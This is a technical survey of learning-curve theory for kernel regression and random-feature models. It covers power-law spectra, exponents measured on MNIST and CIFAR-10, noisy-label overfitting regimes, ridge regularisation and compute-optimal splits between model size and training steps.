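Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, obtained the same total error by two other methods and split it by direction. They showed that one more training example always reduces the error by a larger percentage in directions with larger eigenvalues. In their split, each direction's error depends only on the target power in that direction, which they describe as an artefact of the approximation.

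### Two branches of the power law

When λ_k is proportional to k^(-α) and there is no ridge, κ is proportional to n^(-α). The directions beyond about n are unlearned, and their target power adds up to a multiple of n^(-(τ−1)). In a direction before n, the remaining error is about p_k·(κ/λ_k)², which is proportional to k^(2α−τ)·n^(-2α). If 2α is larger than τ − 1, the sum of these errors comes mostly from directions near n and again scales as n^(-(τ−1)). If 2α is smaller, it comes mostly from the first few directions and scales as n^(-2α). Therefore

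E ∝ n^(-min(τ−1, 2α)).

In the first branch, the error is the target power in directions the student has not yet learned. The kernel sets the order in which the student learns the directions, but its exponent α does not affect how fast the error falls. The second branch applies to targets with almost no power beyond the first n directions. The remaining error comes from slight shrinkage of weights the student has nearly learned, and a steeper kernel spectrum would reduce it. Bordelon and colleagues conclude that α should be at least (τ−1)/2. A random teacher has τ = α, so it is always in the first branch, with exponent α − 1.

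A fixed ridge changes the exponent once n exceeds roughly ρ^(-1/(α−1)). The term ρ/κ then makes up most of n, so κ falls only as 1/n and the number of learned directions grows as n^(1/α) instead of n. According to Bordelon and colleagues, the exponent becomes min(τ−1, 2α)/α. When τ−1 is the smaller term, this equals the one-pass SGD exponent, (τ−1)/α, because the eigenvalue at the boundary of learning also falls as one over the number of examples in one-pass SGD.

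For α = τ = 2, the formula gives kernel regression an error of about 1.5/n as a share of the label variance. After 1,000 examples, its error is 0.15% and the boundary lies near direction 640. One-pass SGD with ηλ_1 = 0.05 has reached only about direction 10 by then, and its error is 5.4%. Halving the error takes twice as many examples with kernel regression and four times as many with one-pass SGD.

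The next table extends the comparison to other spectra, with noise-free labels and no ridge.

| Input spectrum | Random teacher, one-pass SGD | Random teacher, exact fit | Target with τ = 2, one-pass SGD | Target with τ = 2, exact fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.3 | t^(-0.23) | n^(-0.3) | t^(-0.77) | n^(-1) |
| α = 1.5 | t^(-0.33) | n^(-0.5) | t^(-0.67) | n^(-1) |
| α = 2 | t^(-0.5) | n^(-1) | t^(-0.5) | n^(-1) |
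| α = 3 | t^(-0.67) | n^(-2) | t^(-0.33) | n^(-1) |
| Exponential | t^(-1) | about e^(-cn) | 1/log t | no decay |

For a fixed target, a steeper power law slows one-pass SGD but hardly affects the exact fit, because computing an exact solution doesn't depend on slow directions converging. With τ = 2, the error is about 1.8/n at α = 1.5, 1.5/n at α = 2 and 1.8/n at α = 3. It is lowest when the spectrum matches the target power.

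The exponential spectrum is an exception. When c is small and n is well above 1/c, the denominator in the error formula is about 1/(cn). For a target with τ = 2, the unlearned power also shrinks as 1/n, so the two effects cancel and the error stays at about 0.6c times the label variance. The student has to fit the unlearned part of the target, and this distorts weights in directions it could otherwise have learned well, as label noise also does.

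All these power laws assume infinitely many directions. With a linear kernel and d directions, d noise-free examples determine the teacher exactly and the error drops to zero.

### Learning in stages on isotropic inputs

If many eigenvalues are equal, the learning curve is a staircase instead of a power law. *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models* analysed inputs whose d components are each +1 or −1 at random, with kernels that depend only on x·x'. The eigenfunctions are products of s different components, and the approximately d^s/s! products of each size s share an eigenvalue of order d^(-s). When n is of order d^L, the student has learned every product of fewer than L components and none with more than L. The error therefore falls in steps, separated by plateaus where more examples barely help. In high dimensions, the height of each plateau equals the power of the target that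 the student has not yet learned, whichever kernel it uses.

Bordelon and colleagues tested their formulas on a similar staircase, with inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. The eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, waves whose frequency increases with their degree. There are roughly d^k/k! harmonics of degree k. The student used the neural tangent kernel of a four-layer network. The measured error at each degree followed the predicted curve and began to fall when the number of examples reached the number of harmonics of that degree.

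They then trained neural networks with SGD. A two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units and 30 inputs matched the kernel theory on targets of a single degree. A four-layer network with 500 units per layer also matched it, needing more than 200 examples to learn a degree-2 target and failing to learn a degree-4 target at any training set size they tried. The theory also fitted a student of width 8,000 that learned from a random two-layer teacher. These experiments support the link between wide networks and kernels, but they provide little evidence about unequal input variances because the inputs were isotropic.

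Bordelon and colleagues also used 8,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. They treated these images as the entire population, computed the eigenfunctions numerically and predicted the error after training on part of the set. The errors of kernel regression and a trained network both followed the prediction. The calculation uses the labels of all 8,000 images, including those outside the training set, so it explains the learning curve but cannot forecast it from the training data.

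### Exponents measured on images

Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2020), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, measured how test error changes with the number of training images, n, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They reduced both to two-way problems: odd against even digits, and one group of five photograph classes against the other. The error fell as about n^(-0.4) on MNIST and n^(-0.1) on CIFAR-10, so halving it takes about six times as many digits but about a thousand times as many photographs. The exponents were almost the same for a Gaussian kernel, which favours very smooth functions, as for a Laplace kernel, which allows rough ones, and almost the same for regression as for classification.

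To explain these values, Spigler and colleagues studied a teacher that is a random function, drawn from a Gaussian random field with its own kernel. The student fits it with a possibly different kernel. In d dimensions, the strength of the teacher's kernel at frequency w decays as w^(-α_T) and that of the student's as w^(-α_S). If the training inputs form a regular grid, the error falls with exponent

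β = min(α_T − d, 2α_S)/d.

The number of waves with frequency below w grows as w^d, so a wave of frequency w has rank k ≈ w^d among the eigenfunctions. This makes α = α_S/d and τ = α_T/d, and the formula becomes min(τ−1, 2α). The inputs here have no preferred direction, and the power laws come from the smoothness of the kernels.

The teacher alone sets the exponent whenever α_T − d is less than 2α_S. Every student smooth enough to meet this condition learns at the same rate, which would explain why the Gaussian and Laplace kernels agree on images. If both kernels are Laplace, β is 1/d. With a Laplace student and a Gaussian teacher, the student sets the exponent, and β = 2 + 2/d, because the student isn't smooth enough to exploit such a regular target. The proof needs the grid, but in simulations with random points on spheres, the measured exponents approached the predicted values as the number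 of examples grew. According to Spigler and colleagues, *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models* had missed the case in which the student sets the exponent.

Under the formula, the target has about βd/2 continuous derivatives. If d is the number of values in an image, 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10, the measured exponents imply about 150 derivatives in both cases, which is implausible. Spigler and colleagues instead estimate how many dimensions the images actually fill. In d dimensions, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour shrinks as n^(-1/d), and measured distances suggest about 15 dimensions for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10. With these values of d, the formula implies about three derivatives for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10.

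The theory can be checked more directly, without using dimension. In the first branch, the error after n examples should be proportional to the target power beyond the n-th eigenfunction. Spigler and colleagues computed this power from the images and labels and predicted exponents of 0.36 for MNIST and 0.07 for CIFAR-10, close to the measured 0.4 and 0.1. The theory covers only squared error, and they leave open why classification should have the same exponent as regression.

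### Why some digits are easier to tell apart

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, measure alignment by the cumulative power C(k), the share of target power in the first k eigenfunctions. If two noise-free targets share the same inputs and kernel, and one has a higher C(k) at every k, that target has the lower error, relative to its total power, for every number of examples. This is because the unlearned fraction 1 − L_k increases with k, so moving power from a later eigenfunction to an earlier one always reduces the error.

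Canatar and colleagues applied this to two MNIST tasks, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s, with the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network. The eigenvalues were very similar in the two tasks, but the cumulative power rose faster for 0s and 1s. The error on that pair also fell faster with more examples, as the theory predicted. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because the two tasks use different images, but the comparison isolates alignment better than most comparisons of real datasets, since the spectra barely differ. They also tested a Gaussian kernel on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets, and again found similar eigenvalues, very different cumulative power, and faster learning on MNIST.

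### Nonlinear kernels on power-law inputs

Most of this theory takes the decay of the kernel's eigenvalues as given. In *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, Wortsman and Loureiro (2025) instead start from Gaussian inputs with a power-law covariance spectrum and derive the eigenvalues of polynomial kernels.

For example, multiplying out the kernel (x·x')² gives a sum of terms x_i·x_j·x'_i·x'_j, so the features are the products x_i·x_j, whose mean square is roughly the product of the two input variances. Wortsman and Loureiro prove more generally that each eigenvalue of a polynomial kernel lies within constant factors of a product of input variances, with one variance for each degree of the corresponding term. However, the eigenfunctions are not exactly products of inputs, and no one has an explicit formula for them.

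If the input variances decay as k^(-α), the eigenvalues of the quadratic kernel are close to (i·j)^(-α), where i and j index input directions. The number of pairs whose product i·j is at most L grows as L·log L, only slightly faster than L, so the sorted eigenvalues also decay as k^(-α), up to logarithmic factors. For α above 1, Wortsman and Loureiro prove this for any pure power of x·x'. Over a finite range, the logarithmic factors would make a fitted slope underestimate α. For example, with α = 2 and at least 1,000 input directions, counting the pairs gives a local exponent of about 1.75 near the 3,500th eigenvalue.

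The analysis of test error covers power-law exponents α between 0 and 1. For these exponents, the total variance would grow without limit as directions are added, so it is rescaled to 1. The largest input variance is then of order d^(-(1−α)), where d is the dimension, while the smallest stays near 1/d for every α. The number of training examples n grows as a power of d. With isotropic inputs, learning a quadratic function of any one direction requires about d² examples. With a power law, a quadratic function of the first direction requires about d^(2(1−α)), but a quadratic function of the last direction still requires about d².

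Simulations with 100 input components agreed. The target was a cubic polynomial of a single component, and the kernel had known eigenfunctions. When the target depended on the first component, the error approached zero at α = 0.9 but levelled off with isotropic inputs over the same range of sample sizes. When it depended on the last component, the error levelled off at the same value in both cases.

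Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026), in *Learning between the peaks*, sharpen the eigenvalue bounds for α up to 1 and extend the error analysis to all α. For α above 1 and targets with τ above 1, they recover both branches of the exponent min(τ−1, 2α) without a ridge, and the same exponent divided by α with a fixed ridge. Here α is now the exponent of the input covariance, so the learning curve follows from the inputs instead of from an assumption about the kernel. If τ is below 1, most of the target power lies in the many low-variance directions. The student then learns the degree-m part of the target abruptly, and only once n exceeds d^m.

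### What the direction of a single-index teacher changes

A single-index teacher computes its label from one weighted sum of the inputs, y = g(v·x), where g is a nonlinear function and v is a fixed direction. Rizzi and colleagues compare three choices of v. For noise-free labels, the table shows either how many examples the student needs to learn the degree-m part of g or how the error falls.

| Direction v | α between 0 and 1 | α above 1, no ridge | α above 1, fixed ridge |
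|---|---|---|---|
| First principal direction | d^(m(1−α)) examples | error ∝ n^(-2α) | error ∝ n^(-2) |
| Random | d^m examples | error ∝ n^(-(α−1)) | error ∝ n^(-(α−1)/α) |
| Last principal direction | d^m examples | just over d^m examples | d^(mα) examples |

The effective ridge explains these entries. A direction with λ_k far below κ takes up about λ_k/κ of the budget, which has the same form as the ridge term ρ/κ. When α is below 1, the kernel has so many tiny high-degree eigenvalues that together they act like a ridge of fixed size, even if ρ is zero. This makes κ proportional to 1/n, so the student needs about 1/λ_k examples to learn direction k. The eigenvalue is of order d^(-m(1−α)) for the m-th power of the first component and d^(-m) for the m-th power of the last.

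When α is above 1 and there is no ridge, the tail is too small to have this effect, and the student again learns roughly as many directions as it has examples. The m-th power of the last component ranks roughly d^m-th among the directions, up to logarithmic factors. With a fixed ridge, learning direction k again takes about 1/λ_k examples, and for this power λ_k is now of order d^(-mα).

A random v spreads the target power in proportion to the input variances, so τ = α. For α above 1, the exponent without a ridge is α − 1, the same as for a linear student with a random linear teacher. Neither the nonlinear function g nor the polynomial kernel changes this exponent, provided the kernel's degree is high enough to represent g.

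Rizzi and colleagues can expand the single-index teacher in Hermite polynomials, the standard orthogonal polynomials for Gaussian variables, but not in the kernel's true eigenfunctions. These results therefore depend on a conjecture that the target power is distributed over the eigenvalues in the same way in both expansions. Their numerical tests support this conjecture.

Wortsman and Loureiro's conclusion that anisotropic inputs can only help kernel regression holds for the range they analysed, α below 1, but fails for steeper spectra, as the last column of the table shows. With α = 2 and a fixed ridge, learning a quadratic function of the last direction requires about d⁴ examples, compared with d² for isotropic inputs.

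## Noisy labels fitted exactly

The exact fits described so far used noise-free labels. Here, each label is instead the teacher's output plus an independent random error with variance σ². A student with more directions than training examples can still fit every label, but it then fits the errors too. How much this harms its predictions on new inputs depends on the spectrum. The harm is greatest for steep spectra, which make a random teacher easy to learn without noise.

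Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify overfitting by how the total test error changes as the number of training examples n grows. The total error is the mean squared error on new, equally noisy labels, so even a perfect copy of the teacher has a total error of σ². Overfitting is benign if the total error tends to σ², tempered if it tends to a larger finite value, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. The excess error is the total error minus σ².

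### The noise factor

Label noise distorts the student's weights in the same way as the unlearned part of the target does, so σ² joins the unlearned target power in the error formula for kernel regression:

E_total = F · (Σ_k p_k·(1 − L_k)² + σ²), with F = n / (n − Σ_k L_k²).

Here L_k = λ_k/(λ_k + κ) is again the fraction of the teacher's weight that the student recovers in direction k, and κ is the effective ridge. As n grows, the unlearned target power vanishes and the total error approaches F·σ², where F is the noise factor.

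Without a ridge, the L_k add up to n, so the denominator of F equals Σ_k L_k(1 − L_k). Only directions that the student has partially learned contribute to this sum. The noise factor is therefore small when there are many such directions and large when the boundary between learned and unlearned directions is sharp.

The steepness of the spectrum sets the sharpness of the boundary. Let s_k be the slope of the spectrum on a log-log plot, which is α for a power law and ck for an exponential. Differentiating L_k gives

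−k · dL_k/dk = s_k · L_k(1 − L_k).

Integrating the left side over k gives the integral of L_k, which is n. So n equals the integral of s_k·L_k(1 − L_k), and F is the average slope of the spectrum over the partially learned directions.

For a power law, the slope is α everywhere, so F = α. Mallinar and colleagues obtained the same limit by evaluating the two sums separately. With α = 2, the total error tends to twice the noise variance as the number of examples grows.

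For an exponential spectrum, the partially learned directions lie close to k = n, where the slope is cn, so F ≈ cn. With c = 0.5 and n = 100, the sum of L_k(1 − L_k) is 1/c = 2. The total error is then about fifty times the noise variance, and it doubles if the number of examples doubles.

Both results assume far more directions than examples. With d directions and n examples, every L_k approaches 1 as n approaches d, and the noise factor diverges for any spectrum. For isotropic inputs, the noise factor is d/(d − n).

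### Where the noise goes

Suppose R directions share the same small variance λ, where R is much larger than the number of training examples n. Counting these directions alone, the dot product of an input with itself is about Rλ, while the dot product of two different inputs is typically only √R·λ. The training examples are therefore nearly orthogonal in these directions, so the student can fit each example's label error with little effect on the others. A new input overlaps slightly with all n training examples, which adds an error of variance σ²·n/R to the prediction.

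The variance λ cancels out of this result because the student needs larger weights to fit the same error in lower-variance directions. The student can fit noise without much harm to generalisation only if there are many low-variance directions and their variances are similar.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, extend this count to unequal eigenvalues. They define two effective ranks for the tail of the spectrum beyond direction k:

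r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i) / λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)² / Σ_{i>k} λ_i².

Both measures equal the number of remaining directions when those directions have equal variance. For a power law with α = 2, R_k is about 3k, so the effective number of remaining directions grows with k. For an exponential spectrum with c = 0.5, R_k is about 4 at every k, so a hundred label errors must be spread over the equivalent of about four directions.

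Let k* be the first k at which r_k reaches a certain constant multiple of n. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the noise contributes an excess error within constant factors of

σ² · (k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The term k*/n is the usual error from estimating k* weights from noisy data, and n/R_{k*} is the error from storing the noise in the tail. Overfitting is benign only if both terms vanish as n grows. Among spectra of the form λ_k = k^(-α)·ln^(-β)(k+1), this happens only if α = 1 and β > 1, when the eigenvalues decay barely fast enough for the total variance to be finite. The slope of such a spectrum and the noise factor both approach 1 very slowly. With β = 2, the formula for F still gives an excess error of about 8% of σ² after a million examples.

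That restriction applies to a fixed spectrum with infinitely many directions. Benign overfitting is much easier to obtain if the number of directions is finite but grows faster than n. Bartlett and colleagues add a small constant to every eigenvalue of an exponential spectrum. Overfitting becomes benign if the added variance, summed over all directions, is small compared with n but not exponentially small. For example, with λ_k = e^(-0.5k) + 0.0001 for 10,000 directions, the noise factor at n = 100 falls from 50 to about 1.08. The student can learn the part of the target that lies along roughly the nine strongest directions, and the other directions absorb most of the noise.

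Mallinar and colleagues had proved that, for fixed spectra, overfitting is benign under Bartlett and colleagues' slow decay, tempered under a power law with α above 1, and catastrophic under decay at least as fast as k^(-log k). In *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023), Zhou, Simon and colleagues covered the spectra between these cases with a criterion based on the ratio k/r_k. Overfitting is benign if the ratio tends to zero, tempered if it tends to a positive number and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. For a power law the limit is α − 1, which is also the excess error in units of σ².

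### Measurements

Mallinar and colleagues tested the power-law result on Gaussian inputs with 10,000 directions and eigenvalues k^(-α), using a fixed target and noise of variance 1. The total error approached α as n grew, and at n = 1,024 it was close to α for the values of α plotted.

They then trained three kernel models on points from a sphere, with pure noise as labels. A Gaussian kernel with a ridge was benign, a Laplace kernel without a ridge was tempered, and a Gaussian kernel without a ridge was catastrophic. The spectra account for the difference. On data that fill d dimensions, the eigenvalues of a Laplace kernel fall as k^(-(d+1)/d), so the predicted excess error is σ²/d. The measured excess shrank roughly in proportion to 1/d.

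The eigenvalues of a Gaussian kernel fall roughly as e^(-k^(2/d)), faster than any power law, but the slope of the spectrum rises very slowly when d is large. In about a thousand dimensions, Mallinar and colleagues saw no divergence even with a million examples. A result for infinite n can therefore be a poor guide to any dataset a researcher could collect.

Neural networks trained to fit noisy labels also looked tempered. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with some labels flipped, the test error of large convolutional networks settled at a nonzero level as the number of training images grew, and this level rose with the share of flipped labels. The theory does not cover these networks, and the experiment did not vary the input spectrum.

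### What the proofs assume about the features

The results above differ in rigour. Bartlett and colleagues prove bounds on the error itself, for any n, if the components of the input along the principal directions are independent and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Their bounds leave the constants unspecified. Mallinar and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues prove exact constants, but only for the formula with κ, which for a general kernel assumes independent Gaussian features.

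Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum*, proved the results for both families of spectra without the Gaussian assumption. If the features are independent with light tails, the excess error stays between two positive constants for a power-law spectrum and grows at least in proportion to n for an exponential one.

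The spectrum alone determines whether overfitting is tempered for a linear student on Gaussian inputs, whose features are independent, but not for kernels in general. A kernel's eigenfunctions are always uncorrelated, but they usually depend on one another, as sin(x) and sin(2x) do. Cheng and colleagues compared two kernels with power-law spectra on points in a disk. Overfitting was tempered for the Laplace kernel, but the error of the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network kept growing with n.

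A strong ridge seems to reduce this sensitivity. In *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024), the noise-free part of the error decayed at the same rate for sine features, independent Gaussian features and random signs.

### Ridge regularisation and early stopping

Any fixed positive ridge makes overfitting benign, even for an exponential spectrum. With a ridge ρ, the student learns only roughly (n/ρ)^(1/α) directions of a power-law spectrum, or ln(n/ρ)/c directions of an exponential one. Both numbers become negligible compared with n as n grows, so the noise factor tends to 1. For c = 0.5 and n = 100, a ridge of 1 lowers the noise factor from 50 to about 1.07. A long, even tail of eigenvalues also acts as a ridge, although the student still fits every label. The 10,000 weak directions in the earlier example, whose variances also added up to 1, had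 nearly the same effect as this ridge.

With a ridge, the student also learns fewer directions of the target, so it loses some signal. For a random teacher with α = 2, noise with a tenth of the signal's variance and 1,000 examples, the exact fit has an excess error of about 10.2% of the signal variance, almost all of it due to noise. The best ridge, about 0.16 if λ_1 = 1, reduces the excess error to 1.3%. Zhou and colleagues prove from the formula that, for any target, the total error of an exact fit is at most F times the error with the best ridge.

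Early stopping has a similar effect because of spectral bias in training time. A student that stops early has hardly changed its weights in the low-variance directions, where it would later fit most of the noise. Mallinar and colleagues trained a small network to learn a constant function from noisy labels. Its test error fell almost to the noise variance, rose once the training error had dropped below that level, and finally settled at a tempered value. In a separate experiment on photographs of the digits 0 and 1 with some labels flipped, networks stopped at the best moment approached zero test error as the training set grew, but networks trained until they fitted every label did not.

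### From noise-free to noisy exponents

Classical theory gives a smaller learning-curve exponent for kernel regression than the min(τ−1, 2α) that Spigler and colleagues and Bordelon and colleagues found, which means slower learning. In *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021) showed that the results are consistent, because the classical ones assume noisy labels and a well-chosen ridge, while the faster rates assume no noise. A single learning curve can pass from one regime to the other.

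Without a ridge, the excess error falls as n^(-s), where s is the noise-free exponent, until it reaches the order of σ² and levels off. If the signal has variance 1, this happens at about n = σ^(-2/s). With α = τ = 2 and a noise variance of 0.0001, it takes about 15,000 examples. With fewer, the curve would look noise-free.

With the best ridge for each n, the curve keeps falling, but its exponent drops from s to s/(1+s). For a random teacher, s is α − 1, so the exponent with noise is (α−1)/α, the same as for one-pass SGD without noise. In the notation used here, the best ridge ρ stays constant as n grows. The next table gives the excess error for a random teacher.

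| Input spectrum | Exact fit, no noise | Exact fit, noisy labels | Best ridge, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5 | n^(-0.5) | levels off at 0.5σ² | n^(-0.33) |
| α = 2 | n^(-1) | levels off at σ² | n^(-0.5) |
| α = 3 | n^(-2) | levels off at 2σ² | n^(-0.67) |
| Exponential | about e^(-cn) | grows as cn·σ² | log(n)/n |

Steeper spectra give better results in the columns without noise or with a ridge, and worse results in the column with noise and no ridge. Because the student fully fits almost as many directions as it has examples, an exact fit both learns quickly and is sensitive to noise.

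Cui and colleagues' derivation takes the number of directions to infinity before n, a step they do not fully justify, but simulations with 10,000 Gaussian features agreed closely with it. They also added Gaussian noise to the labels of real images and estimated the exponents from the kernel's spectrum and the labels, not from the learning curves. On pictures of T-shirts and coats, a polynomial kernel without a ridge showed both the fast decline and the plateau on the same curve. With the best ridge, the change of exponent was harder to see because it is small for those images, from s at about 0.34 to the noisy exponent at about 0.25.

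### Labels from a weaker model

The errors in a student's labels can also come from another model. Zeinalpour and Najafi fit a weak linear model exactly to n noisy labels. They then fit a linear student to the weak model's predictions on m new inputs, again exactly and without a ridge penalty. If m is at least the number of directions d, the student becomes a copy of the weak model. With fewer examples, it keeps only a fraction of the weak model's weight in each direction, and the fraction is larger in directions with more variance. The fractions sum to m, just as the learnabilities in kernel regression sum to n.

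When the variances are unequal, this loss filters out noise, because the student keeps the largest share of the weak model's weight in the directions where the weak model is most reliable. These are the high-variance directions if the teacher's weights have equal magnitude, since the ratio of noise to signal in the weak model's weight is then proportional to 1/λ_k.

With isotropic inputs, every direction keeps the same fraction m/d. The student's average excess error is then m/d times the weak model's excess error plus (1 − m/d) times the error of always predicting zero. The student therefore cannot beat, on average, a weak model that is better than predicting zero. A student with an explicit ridge and plenty of examples can beat such a model, because the ridge shrinks all the weights instead of discarding a random part of them. The weak model's noise makes its weights too large on average,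 so shrinking them slightly always helps.

Whether the filter helps on power-law inputs depends on the noise factor. Suppose that m is large but much smaller than n, and that noise gives the weak model an excess error V. Almost all of that noise lies in directions the student does not learn, where it acts as fresh label noise. Fitting it exactly adds (α−1)·V to the student's error, so the net reduction in error relative to the weak model is (2−α)·V, which is positive only if α is below 2. Zeinalpour and Najafi prove that when m and n grow in proportion to d, the student outperforms the weak model at every m below d if α is between 1 and 2. For α between 2 and about 2.41, it does so only if m/d exceeds a critical value.

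The simulations used 400 directions, 200 noisy labels and a noise variance of 0.5. The student became more accurate than the weak model at about 17 examples for α = 1.8 and at about 38 for α = 2.2. With a noise variance of 2 and α = 2.2, the student was more accurate with one or two examples, less accurate with 3 to 29, and more accurate again with more. The student is more accurate at first because the noise factor gives the weak model an excess error of at least 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The signal's variance is only about 1.5, so a student that has learned almost nothing and predicts values near zero has a smaller error.

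## Random-feature students of limited size and the choice of optimiser

Kernel regression puts no limit on the size of the student, because a kernel can have infinitely many eigenfunctions. But a neural network has a fixed number of parameters, and its designer has to choose that number, how long to train the network and which algorithm to use. The power-law random-feature model is a simple version of the testbed in which all three choices matter.

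### The model and its loss floor

The inputs have d principal directions with eigenvalues k^(-α), and a linear teacher labels them with target power proportional to k^(-τ). A fixed random matrix W mixes the d input components into N features, where N is smaller than d:

z_j = W_1j·x_1 + ... + W_dj·x_d.

The entries of W are independent and Gaussian with variance 1/N. The student predicts θ_1·z_1 + ... + θ_N·z_N and trains only the N weights θ_j. Its prediction is linear in the inputs, but the vectors of input weights it can represent form only a random N-dimensional subspace.

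This linear projection stands in for a nonlinear layer. Maloney and colleagues start from CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 values each. A linear map to more than 3,072 features only adds zero eigenvalues, but a random layer with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, extends the power law. A linear map from a very large input space down to N features gives the same kind of spectrum and is much easier to analyse.

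Suppose the student trains to convergence on unlimited noise-free examples. The remaining error is the loss floor, the part of the target that N features cannot express. To calculate it, multiply the k-th component of every weight vector by √λ_k, so that squared distances between weight vectors become test errors. The teacher turns into a vector with squared components p_k. Each column of W turns into a random vector whose k-th component has variance proportional to λ_k, which is also how the components of a training input vary. Projecting the teacher onto N random features is therefore the same geometrical problem as projecting it onto N training inputs, which kernel regression has already solved. On average, the features capture a fraction L_k = λ_k/(λ_k + κ) of the target power in direction k, and κ takes the value that makes these fractions add up to N. The floor is

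E_floor = Σ_k p_k·(1 − L_k).

A student with N random features captures roughly the top N directions by variance. As in kernel regression with N examples, it captures most of the target power in directions ranked well before N and little in those ranked well after. Each feature mixes all the inputs, but the high-variance directions dominate every mixture, and the student can separate about as many of them as it has features.

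The target power beyond direction N adds up to a multiple of N^(-(τ−1)). Before direction N, the missing power is about p_k·κ/λ_k, which is proportional to k^(α−τ)·N^(-α). If τ is below α + 1, these losses come mostly from directions near N and also scale as N^(-(τ−1)). If τ is above α + 1, they come mostly from the first few directions and scale as N^(-α). The floor is therefore

E_floor ∝ N^(-min(τ−1, α)),

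in agreement with the formula of Paquette and colleagues. A random teacher has τ = α and always falls in the first case. For strongly aligned targets, a shortage of features is worse than a shortage of examples, whose exponent was min(τ−1, 2α). Too few examples leave a weight error proportional to κ/λ_k, which enters the test error squared. Too few features leave a missing share of power proportional to κ/λ_k itself.

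For α = τ = 2, the error floor is about 1.5/N of the label variance. A student that used exactly the N strongest directions would reach 0.6/N, so the random mixing raises the floor by a factor of about 2.5 but leaves the exponent of N unchanged.

### Too few features or too few examples

For a student with N features trained to convergence on n noise-free examples from a random teacher, with no ridge, Maloney and colleagues find that the error is the floor multiplied by 1/(1 − N/n) when N is below n. When N is above n, the same formula holds with N and n exchanged. The symmetry follows from the geometry above, in which features and examples are both random vectors with the same spectrum. The error diverges at N = n, where the student fits every example exactly but has no freedom left to keep its weights small.

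A well-chosen ridge removes the peak. In simulations with 6,000 input directions and the best ridge for each case, the error closely followed

E = L_0·(1/N + 1/n)^(α−1),

where L_0 is a constant. For α = 2, the error is 1.5% of the label variance with 100 features and unlimited examples, 1.65% with 1,000 examples and 3% with 100. Most of the examples beyond the first thousand or so are wasted on a student of this size. If the product N·n is fixed, the error is lowest when N = n, so with a ridge the balanced choice is the best one and without a ridge it is the worst.

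The formula is a special case of one that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to language models in 2020, in which size and data have separate exponents. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues had described what happens when one resource is scarce and the other practically unlimited. The error falls as a power of the scarce resource, with an exponent that the spectrum determines. The limit on the abundant resource adds only a small excess error, which shrinks in inverse proportion to that resource whatever the spectrum. The symmetric formula behaves the same way, so when n is much larger than N, the error exceeds the floor by a fraction (α−1)·N/n. According to Maloney and colleagues, the earlier analysis assumed a power law of infinite extent, whereas theirs keeps the number of input directions finite.

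### Dividing a compute budget

If new examples are free but computation is not, the relevant budget is C = N·t, the number of features times the number of one-pass SGD steps with one example each. Paquette and colleagues ask which N gives the lowest error for a given C. With a constant learning rate and α above 1, they find that the error is, up to constant factors, a sum of four terms:

- t^(-(τ−1)/α), from directions the student has not yet had time to learn
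- N^(-min(τ−1, α)), the loss floor
- N^(-1)·t^(-(α−1)/α), from distortion by the random matrix, which matters only if τ is above α + 1
- t^(-(2α−1)/α), from the scatter of single-example steps

The distortion term arises because W spreads a small part of the strongest directions over many slow ones. A student could eventually learn these small parts, but Paquette and colleagues show that adding features is always a better use of compute than training longer to learn them.

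The best N lies where two of the terms are equal. The "4+3" in the paper's title refers to four phases, some of which split into three subphases in total. Only three combinations occur when α is above 1.

| Target | Terms in balance | Best number of features | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ below α + 1 | Unlearned directions and floor | C^(1/(α+1)) | C^(-(τ−1)/(α+1)) |
| τ between α + 1 and 2α | Unlearned directions and distortion | C^((τ−α)/τ) | C^(-(τ−1)/τ) |
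| τ above 2α | Scatter and distortion | C^(1/2) | C^(-(2α−1)/(2α)) |

For example, with α = 2, a random teacher, ηλ_1 = 0.05 and a budget of C = 10^9, the floor is about 1.5/N of the label variance and the error from unfinished training is about 1.7/√t of it. If the two add, the error is lowest, at 0.31%, with about 1,460 features and 690,000 steps. It rises to 1.6% with 100 features, nearly all of it from the floor, and to 0.55% with 10,000 features, nearly all of it from unfinished training. With a budget a thousand times larger, the best choice would be ten times as many features and a hundred times as many steps, which would reduce the error tenfold.

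The table also shows that the exponent of the lowest error depends on the input spectrum when the target is fixed. With τ = 2.8, the exponent is 0.58 at α = 1.2, 0.64 from α = 1.4 to α = 1.8, and 0.45 at α = 3. It is lower for flatter spectra because of scatter and for steeper ones because of slow directions. For a student with no size limit and a small learning rate, a steeper spectrum could only slow learning.

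In the last row of the table, features and steps should grow in equal proportion, whatever the exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended the same proportion for language models in 2022, but this match is weak evidence that language data belong in that row, because two of the phases for α below 1 have the same rule.

Paquette and colleagues tested the theory with 200 to 12,800 features at α = 1.4 and τ = 2.8. The lowest error fell as C^(-0.648), compared with a predicted C^(-0.643), and the fitted exponent for the best number of features was between 0.51 and 0.53, compared with a predicted 0.5. Near some phase boundaries, however, the measured exponents were still drifting at the largest sizes a modern graphics processor can reach in a day, which Paquette and colleagues take as a warning about scaling laws fitted to data. Their analysis also relies on a deterministic approximation to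 the random matrix. The approximation matches the simulations, but they did not prove it accurate enough for this purpose.

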